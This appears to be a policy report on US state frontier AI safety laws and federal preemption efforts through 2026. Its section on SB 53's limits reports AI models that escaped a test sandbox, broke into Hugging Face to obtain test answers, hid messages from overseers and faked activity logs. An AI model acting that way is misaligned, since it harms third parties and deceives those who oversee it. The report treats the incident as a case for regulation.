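Some results of the law are public, such as the compliance framework Anthropic published in December 2025, but much of the system is confidential. Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of internal risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The portal that receives these summaries also takes incident reports from developers and the public. The law exempts these documents from public-records requests, so outsiders can't count them or judge their quality. Cal OES must start publishing an anonymized annual summary of incidents in 2027. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", Mission Local reported.

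California's SB 53 gives officials no routine way to detect violations. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The first public accusation came from a watchdog group, which alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed this and said that the relevant passage of its framework was ambiguous, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. Because SB 53 holds companies to the wording of their own frameworks, it gives them a reason to write those frameworks vaguely.

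The incident that most exposed SB 53's limits began in OpenAI's research systems in July 2026, when the company was testing how well its models could hack with the usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the test answers. They carried out about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, according to a Politico article quoted in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause five days later. At the August hearing, Cal OES official Jonathan Snow said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law.

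Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the only one of the law's four categories of reportable incident that could apply was a model deceiving its developer. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that this category has three conditions. The model has to deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the deception has to occur "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and the incident has to show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

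SB 53's exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so KQED read the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside the company knew whether the models had tried to hide their actions. In late August, an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make deception much more likely than it appeared when Snow testified, though lawyers could still argue about whether the incident showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Cal OES's position was reasonable in early August, but the later evidence makes it harder to defend.

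A mandatory report might not have given the state much information anyway. SB 53 requires little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. OpenAI's voluntary account gave more detail and appeared eight days after the attack ended. But OpenAI restricted outside investigators METR and Redwood to the period from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

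Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about the reporting duty, because SB 1047 counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as a safety incident if the behavior demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That test is demanding, but it doesn't require deception. It is less certain that yearly audits would have caught the weakness in the test environment beforehand.

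Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation of the hack. Alabama's attorney general has also opened one and sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Neither needs SB 53 to ask questions, and Alabama's subpoena shows that states other than California can do so. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December.

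*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie guide to implementing laws like SB 53, says California still has to settle which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. Coverage matters because revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up that trained a very powerful model but had nothing to sell would escape the duty to publish a framework. The guide also says California needs more capacity to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents. It still calls the law a critical first step, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar ones. Cuéllar, one of the guide's writers, helped design the approach it assesses.

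### The laws and recommendations of 2026

Two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 begin to build the missing system of outside checks. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a procedure for the state to recognize "independent verification organizations" qualified to review AI models for safety risks. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Auditors assess whether a system complies with state law, while verification organizations look at its risks and recommend ways to reduce them. An earlier version of SB 813, sponsored by the nonprofit Fathom, would have had a state commission write the standards, according to another California State Assembly analysis. California was the third state to enact a law of this kind, after Connecticut and Virginia, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave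 of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

Neither law forces a frontier lab to hire a verifier. Newsom took up that question on September 18, soon after signing them. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought forward the work on SB 813 and AB 1405. The state's Government Operations Agency now has until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria for verification organizations, instead of January 2028, and until December 1, 2027, to complete the first tasks for the registry. The order also gave the agency two months to consider four changes to the law:

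- placing verification organizations inside the large labs for periodic audits
- having them check the labs' safety frameworks and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing tests of whether it works
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include more losses of control

An executive order can direct state agencies, but it can't impose duties like these on private companies unless a statute authorizes it. The agency's report, which Newsom released on November 18, is only advice. Four outside experts contributed to it: former White House chief digital officer Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study and Rob Reich of Stanford.

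The report goes beyond the questions in the order. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, instead of letting each write its own. Companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

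A cap on recursive self-improvement would depend on the labs' location more than any rule now in force does, because the work would happen inside a company, possibly with no product on sale. California would have little power over that work outside its borders, as with other internal research. A cap would therefore make full use of the state's position, but it would also give labs a stronger reason to move the research elsewhere.

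### A rule for companies that do research in California

A proposed ballot initiative, number 25-0034, would have used location even more directly. California voters can pass a law themselves if its backers collect enough signatures to put it on the ballot. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), the measure would have created a seven-member AI Safety Commission with power over "frontier AI companies". To qualify as one, a company would have had to conduct substantial AI research and development in California, exceed a threshold for valuation, spending or another measure of size, and control AI systems above a level of capability that the commission would set.

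The research condition makes this a location-based rule. It would have covered a San Francisco lab that had no product yet, but not a lab that sold to millions of Californians and did all its research in London. Companies would have needed yearly certification of their plans to prevent harms such as loss of human control and mass unemployment. They would also have had to notify the commission before expanding their systems' capabilities. The commission could have delayed an expansion in limited circumstances, investigated companies, and issued emergency orders.

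Fines could have reached 20% of a company's revenue from California, and yearly fees 0.5%. A lab with $1 billion in annual revenue from the state could have faced a fine of up to $200 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, and a yearly fee of up to $5 million. In some cases, the commission could have based the fee on research spending in California, so a lab with few customers there would still have paid. Executives who knowingly and willfully broke certain rules could have gone to prison for two to six years.

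The initiative has not become law, and it is unclear how far its backers got in collecting signatures. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which assesses proposals for the Legislature, said this design might lead companies to change their research or investment in California, which could affect state and local tax revenue. It did not predict whether they would.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who it covers | Independent checks on labs | Shutdown |
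|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Yearly audits | Developer must be able to shut a model down |
| SB 53 | In force | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | None required | No provision |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted, agency work due in 2027 | Verification organizations and auditors | Rules for those who do the checking | No provision |
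| November 2026 report | Recommendations only | All AI companies, for baseline standards | Required from training to deployment | State could order it in an emergency |
| Initiative 25-0034 | Not law | Large AI companies doing substantial research in California | Audits by a state commission | Commission could issue emergency orders |

### What cities can do

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, but the city can't pass its own version of SB 53. The law overrides any city or county rule adopted on or after January 1, 2025, that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A city ordinance requiring these developers to undergo audits for bioweapons risk would be invalid, even if it were stricter than state law.

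The clause is narrow, so labs are still subject to the same general local rules as other businesses. Cities decide where offices can go and inspect them for fire safety. They also tax companies, though a tax is more likely to affect where a lab rents space than how it tests its models. Cities can restrict how their own departments use AI, as San Francisco did in 2019 when it barred city agencies from using facial recognition. Permits are a stronger tool in places with large data centers, such as Memphis, but the Bay Area labs mostly occupy office towers.

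San Francisco's city attorney can also sue companies on behalf of the state's people over unlawful or deceptive business practices, under California's unfair competition law. In 2024, the city attorney used that law against websites that generate fake nude images. A lab that misled customers about its product could face a similar suit. But only the state attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and a court might reject a city's attempt to enforce the same duties through the unfair competition law.

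### Expertise or influence?

One common explanation of how the labs' presence affects California politics is that legislators who live near the labs learn about AI earlier and have more reason to act. The opposing explanation, also common, is that a state that hosts a rich industry comes to depend on it and treats it leniently.

Some evidence supports the first explanation. Of the legislators who wrote the bills, Wiener represents San Francisco, Bauer-Kahan represents suburbs east of the bay, and McNerney's district reaches into the same area. Wiener introduced SB 1047 more than two years before the Hugging Face attack. But some Bay Area Democrats in Congress opposed the bill, so being near the labs doesn't determine which side a politician takes. Expertise can also come from elsewhere. Hadfield and Nelson, two of the four experts behind the November report, work at institutions on the East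 Coast. California has also long regulated industries centered elsewhere. It set its own limits on car exhaust in the 1960s, when the big American carmakers were in Detroit.

The amendments to SB 53 fit the second explanation. They removed the audits, reduced the penalty, ended the attorney general's power to update definitions and narrowed the protection for whistleblowers, all of which favored the companies. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the tech industry. Activists quoted in *State Yields on AI Laws* (Wong, 2025) thought companies' warnings about leaving the state had also worked. In August 2025, Meta announced a political committee to spend tens of millions of dollars supporting industry-friendly candidates in California elections.

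The labs also lobby in Washington and Brussels, so none of this proves that their influence in California comes from being located there. The state's economic interest in them is more directly tied to being their home. The Legislative Analyst's warning about tax revenue would make little sense in a state without labs. Newsom's executive order on the dangers of AI begins with California's economy and its 32 of the top 50 AI companies, the same count he gave in his veto message two years earlier.

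The labs' presence also gives their employees a voice in California politics, and many of them disagree with their employers. Staff of OpenAI and Anthropic have given hundreds of thousands of dollars in support of Wiener's campaign for Congress, according to Mission Local, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development. San Francisco legislators hear from these people as voters and donors. In August 2026, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI may have been alarmed by the attack, wanted to repair its reputation, or expected strict rules to be harder for smaller competitors to meet.

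The evidence supports both explanations, at different stages. Local knowledge and concern help explain why California wrote these bills so early, and the industry's economic weight helps explain why the 2025 law was weaker than its drafts. The Hugging Face attack explains the change in 2026 better than either does. Newsom made his proposals for audits and shutdowns after the attack, and he had less than two months left in office when he released the report. Becerra and the new Legislature will have to deal with the lobbying over those proposals.

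## Can states without a large cluster regulate the labs?

New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, although none of the ten leading developers has its main office in either state. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do have offices in New York. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has enforced them yet.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. Its sponsors were Alex Bores, an Assembly member from Manhattan and former computer engineer, and Andrew Gounardes, a state senator from Brooklyn. Their bill was much stricter than the current law. It would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according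 to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), so it could have covered a lab with no revenue. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An early draft also required outside audits and protected whistleblowers.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, but only after the legislature's leaders had agreed to rewrite it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The technology industry had also pressed for changes, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The state senate approved the new text by 58 votes to 1, and Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026. The new law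 is close to California's. It drops the ban on risky releases, cuts the maximum fines by 90%, and replaces the spending test with California's revenue threshold of $500 million.

The current text of New York's law, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. Deploying a model means making it available to someone outside the company, so the law would apply to a Paris lab above the thresholds if it had a single customer in Manhattan. It is less clear how the law applies to models that labs use only internally. The law does not cover a model that runs and has users only in San Francisco. But if staff in OpenAI's or Anthropic's New York offices used the model, the state could argue that it was operating partly in New York. A branch office might therefore give New York some of the power over unreleased models that California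 has because the labs are based there.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 72-hour reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office can add reporting requirements without a new law, which no California agency can do under SB 53. Large developers must also register, name their major owners and pay a share of the office's costs. The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to owe it.

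New York is building its own expertise but has little so far. In September 2026, a little over three months before enforcement begins, Hochul announced that DIGIT, the state's AI oversight office, had made its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, who previously ran compliance at an AI security company in California (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, DIGIT opened registration and the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Hochul also launched a state research center that month to study whether AI systems are safe and whether people can manipulate them (CBS News, 2026, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*).

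### Illinois's audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the first law in the country to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill and that it passed with broad support from both parties. Trade groups objected to its possible effects on legal liability and open-source developers.

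The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor starting in 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has complied, where it fell short and how well its internal controls work. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

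These audits check whether a lab has followed its safety framework and met its disclosure duties. They do not test whether its models are safe, so a lab with a vague framework could pass. The lab can also make auditors work on its premises and restrict their note-taking. State officials receive the redacted report, so the auditor may know more about a lab's failures than the government does.

### What the later states copied

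| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Thresholds | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Publish, follow and review yearly | Same | Same |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule | 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule |
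| Registration and fees | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Outside audits | None | None | Yearly |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of catastrophic risk and its four categories of reportable incident almost word for word. They also copied the weaknesses, including the narrow conditions for reporting a model that deceives its developer. OpenAI's models began their attack on Hugging Face three days after Pritzker signed the Illinois law. If both new laws had been in force, lawyers could have had the same argument under them as under California's law about whether OpenAI had to report the attack. All three laws penalize only large developers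 for failing to report, so a smaller developer could hide an incident without risking a fine under them.

Illinois's whistleblower section also resembles California's, but it may protect far fewer people. A state's employment law mainly covers people who work there, and most of the labs' safety staff work elsewhere.

The new laws go further on deadlines, registration, repeat fines and, in Illinois, audits. A large developer that failed to report the same incident to all three states could owe up to $3 million in total if it was a first violation in each. For a repeat violation, the maximum would be $7 million, because the limit rises in the other two states but not in California. Both sums are small for companies with billions in revenue.

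### The California effect

Political scientists use the term "California effect" for the spread of strict rules from a large, rich market to other places. David Vogel coined it in the 1990s, with California's limits on car exhaust as a leading example. Companies may find it cheaper to follow one strict rule everywhere, or legislators elsewhere may copy the rule. Both mechanisms apply to frontier AI laws. When a lab publishes a safety framework to comply with California law, people everywhere can read it, and legislators in other states can then require the same document at almost no extra cost to the lab.

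The first law, California's, was fairly easy to obey because much of it required practices that major companies already claimed to follow, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* points out. Matching definitions also save a company from assessing the same model twice under different tests. Companies therefore lobby for matching text, and governors can present it as a benefit to business. At the signing, Hochul described New York's law as creating "a unified benchmark" with California.

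*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains the similarity differently. It argues that state, European and voluntary company rules developed together because the same experts, campaigners and companies worked on many of them. Key state legislators also coordinated their bills. On this account, the laws would look alike even if California had little influence of its own.

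The order of events supports parts of both explanations. New York's legislature passed its own bill before SB 53 became law, so it didn't simply copy California. Hochul then used SB 53 as the model for her amendments, which weakened the bill. The 72-hour deadline was in SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, and legislators in New York and Illinois later adopted it.

Law firms disagree about how uniform the three state laws are. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework", while *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's law. But a lab can satisfy all three states by meeting the shortest deadline and hiring one auditor. Most of the provisions that differ add to California's duties without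 contradicting them, and the definitions and framework duties, where differences would cause more difficulty, match closely. For the added duties, the strictest state will probably influence company practice more than the first state to legislate. Illinois's audits will also produce public reports that California officials can read.

Little of this depends on where the labs are. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who described a similar "Brussels effect" for European rules, attributes it mainly to a market's size, its regulators' capacity and strictness, and whether companies can cheaply make a separate version of their product for that market. California would still be a market of about 39 million people if every lab moved to Seattle. Being the labs' home state mattered more for timing, because local knowledge and concern helped California write the model that others copied.

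A state without labs can also learn from states that have them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York pass confidential safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT share reports with other government bodies. If New York shared them this way, a state with no frontier AI law could learn about an incident within days.

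### The campaign against Alex Bores

In 2026, Bores ran for Congress in a Manhattan district where the main contest was the Democratic primary on June 23. His opponents included Leading the Future, a political committee that wants Congress, not the states, to lead on AI regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. According to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026), the committee had spent $7.6 million against Bores through a subsidiary by mid-June. Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million to support him, and Chris Larsen, an investor in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million.

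Bores does not appear to have won. The Greek site hashmag.gr (2026) called the race a $27 million proxy war that ended in a draw, and in September Spangler identified him only as an Assembly member. His supporters had spent more than his opponents and he faced several well-known rivals, so the result is weak evidence of what the attack ads achieved.

The advertising spending in New York shows that AI companies and their investors can put pressure on a politician in a state where they employ relatively few people. In California, they can also point to jobs and tax revenue. Bores warned that the spending would deter other legislators, but Pritzker signed Illinois's stricter law 13 days after the primary. The industry was also divided, so a legislator who supports regulation might gain rich allies as well as rich opponents. Lobbying over the RAISE Act had a clearer effect than the campaign,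 because the law lost its ban on risky releases and most of its fines before the primary.

### Does hosting labs make a state more willing to regulate?

A state with few labs has less to lose if they leave. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill than California's SB 53, and Illinois enacted the audits that California's legislators had removed. In July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul also ordered a one-year moratorium on building large data centers, another sign that the state is willing to restrict the industry. But she had earlier weakened the RAISE Act, much as California's legislators weakened SB 53. New York and California ended up with similar laws, although only California is home to the labs.

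Other states without a leading lab have not passed comparable laws. In Michigan, Republican legislator Sarah Lightner introduced H.B. 4668, which would require outside audits of developers that spent more than $5 million on a model and more than $100 million on models over the previous year. CSIS found in mid-2026 that the bill was not close to approval. A milder Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, was also still pending. It used California's thresholds and did not require audits. An earlier Illinois bill, H.B. 3506, used a spending test like Michigan's, but the state instead enacted SB 315, which uses California's thresholds.

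CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills have failed while modest ones based on existing company practice have become law. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act fit that pattern. Illinois's audits fit it less well, and Massachusetts shows that a modest bill may not pass quickly.

Three enacted laws are too few to separate the effect of hosting labs from other causes. California, New York and Illinois are all large states with Democratic governors, and the later laws borrowed from the first, so the three are not independent cases. All the leading American developers have their main offices in California except Microsoft, which is based in Washington state, and CSIS's comparison includes no frontier bill from that state.

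Any conclusion about the effect of hosting a leading developer would be fragile. One of the two states that host one has a frontier law like SB 53 (50%), compared with two of the other 48 (about 4%). If Newsom had vetoed SB 53 as he vetoed SB 1047, the first figure would be zero.

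## Can Washington override the states?

Congress can override state AI laws by passing a statute, because valid federal law preempts, or displaces, conflicting state law. A president can't preempt a state law by decree, but the Justice Department can ask courts to strike one down, and federal agencies can try to withhold grants from states that keep it. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a preemption statute, and neither lawsuits nor funding threats had removed the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois.

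### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law regulating AI for ten years. The bill included no federal safety rules to replace those laws. A special procedure lets budget bills pass the Senate with a simple majority, but it excludes provisions that have little to do with money. Partly for that reason, supporters in the Senate tied the ban to broadband grants.

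On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* attributes the ban's defeat to opposition from state legislators, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans. Senators were less opposed to preemption than the count suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise failed and the ban was clearly going to lose.

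Later that year, supporters threatened to add a similar limit to the annual defense bill, according to the AI Now Institute's *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI*. More than 200 lawmakers signed a letter against it. The attempt also split the Republican Party. Republican-led states were writing their own rules for technology companies, and many of their members of Congress did not want to override them, Whittaker explained in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*.

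### Executive Order 14365

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order suggested that the task force argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal rules preempt it. The Commerce Department was to list the state laws it considered "onerous". Two independent agencies, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, were to look for ways to use their existing powers to preempt state laws.

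The Task Force can win only if a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety, so there is little federal law for SB 53 to conflict with.

The order also threatened states' shares of a $42 billion federal broadband program. States with onerous AI laws would lose any of their share that they did not need to build networks. California's whole allocation was about $1.9 billion, less than 1% of one year's state budget, and only some of that was at risk. The order also told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants, which could put more money at risk. But courts generally require Congress to authorize such conditions, and senators had just voted down a ban on state AI laws tied to the same program. This pressure is strongest on the states that most need the money, whether or not they host a lab.

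### The Colorado case

The Justice Department's first court challenge to an AI law was against one from Colorado, which has none of the leading labs. SB24-205, passed in 2024, covered AI systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a mortgage, a job or a place at a university. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended differences in how a system treated people of different races or sexes. The executive order had singled out this law by name.

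xAI sued on April 9, 2026. Besides its claim under the Commerce Clause, it argued that the law violated the First Amendment by pressing the company to change what its Grok model tells users. Two weeks later, the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on different grounds. It argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection in two ways. The law made companies prevent unintentional disparities, which the department thought would push them to treat people differently by race and sex. It also exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress historic discrimination.

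Colorado then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being. In May, before a judge had ruled on the constitutional claims, the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new version drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and relies more on telling people when an automated system has affected an important decision about them. This removed the main target of both complaints, and no ruling on the constitutional claims appears to have followed.

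The lawsuits may have hastened the rewrite, but they were not its only cause. Colorado's governor had voiced doubts when he signed the original law, and the legislature had already postponed it once, to June 2026. Colorado's experience therefore shows that a federal lawsuit can add to the pressure on a state whose leaders already have doubts about its law, but it is weaker evidence of how a lawsuit would affect a state that wants to keep its law.

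### California's laws in court

As of early December 2026, the Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53. Its Colorado argument would not work against SB 53, which has no provisions on race, sex or diversity. The department would have to rely on the First Amendment or on the Commerce Clause, which is a weak basis for challenging a state's regulation of research inside its own borders.

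A private lawsuit is testing the First Amendment argument against another California law. AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to publish a summary of its training data. xAI sued California's attorney general in late 2025, claiming violations of the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking property without compensation, and xAI says its knowledge of its training data is a trade secret. CAIDP, which supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming secrecy over personal and copyrighted material it got from other people. CAIDP also says that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

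On March 4, 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). Outside groups filed their arguments in July, including the Knight Institute, which argued in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that large AI companies hold a monopoly on information about how their systems work, and that transparency laws can break it. CAIDP expected a ruling before the end of the year, but the court does not appear to have issued one by early December.

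The appeal matters for SB 53 because both laws require companies to publish information about their models. If the Ninth Circuit ruled broadly that a state can't compel such disclosures, SB 53's requirement to publish safety frameworks would be open to the same challenge. A narrow ruling about trade secrets would be less of a threat, because SB 53 lets companies redact them.

California can also use general laws that are not specific to AI. In mid-November 2026, Rob Bonta, who had been investigating the Hugging Face attack, sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Most 2026 federal proposals would not preempt general laws, so a suit based on those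 laws could probably proceed even if Congress preempted SB 53.

### The bills of 2026

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would bar states from enforcing laws that specifically target the development of AI models. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, the ban would end after three years and would not affect general laws, common-law claims such as product liability, or laws on how people use or deploy AI.

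Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in exchange. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) says it would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and preempt AB 2013 outright. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft's text does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it outright. Either way, the state law would stop applying, but "federalized" duties would continue under a national version that state attorneys general could enforce.

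That version was stronger than SB 53 in some respects. Fines could reach up to $1 million a day, while SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. Federally licensed private verifiers would assess whether a lab's safety measures were good enough, not just whether the lab had followed its own framework. The draft was weaker on coverage. It set a minimum revenue even for ordinary frontier developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted, while the state laws set one only for large developers. A start-up with a powerful model and no revenue would have been exempt from the federal duties, and the ban would have stopped states from imposing their own.

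The sponsors revised the draft for seven weeks and introduced part of it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. According to Capitol Releases, they narrowed the preemption, and the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the bill. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, says the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk. AB 2013 would probably survive this version because it covers training data rather than catastrophic risk. But *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the preemption would start at once and, unlike the June version, never expire. It also criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no channel to report violations.

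A Senate plan from September would give the federal government even more power. Senators Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A company whose model was blocked could challenge the decision in federal court. The plan would also override state laws, but it was unclear which ones because the senators had not published the text.

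House plans in November would instead keep stronger state laws. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19 and said the full text would follow. The details could therefore still change.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | State laws it would leave | What it would add federally | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
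| Moratorium, 2025 | Almost all laws regulating AI, for ten years | General laws | No safety duties | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| Great American AI Act, June | Laws targeting model development, for three years | General laws and laws on use | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits, fines | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July | New duties on developers for catastrophic risk, with no end date | Laws on other subjects | Similar duties, plus emergency orders to suspend a model | In House committees |
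| Senate plan, September | Not settled in public | Not settled in public | Duty of care, power to block releases | No text published |
| House plans, November | Weaker state laws | Stronger state laws | A federal minimum | Summary published |

None of these plans became law before the midterm elections in November. As of late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a mild one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Democrats then won enough seats to control both chambers from January 2027, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

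Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses. A new bill will usually need 60 votes in the Senate, and it will still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. The election therefore makes a broad ban on state laws less likely, but it does not give Democrats the power to pass a federal minimum on their own. Democrats also disagree among themselves about preemption, as the work of Trahan and Klobuchar shows.

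### Why a ban on development laws hits California hardest

Every state has residents who use AI, so a ban on state laws about *use* would take about the same powers from each state. California and Ohio, for example, could no longer regulate how landlords screen tenants with a chatbot. The 2025 moratorium would have had this effect across the country. By November 2025, 38 states had adopted more than 100 AI-related laws that year, according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* (2025).

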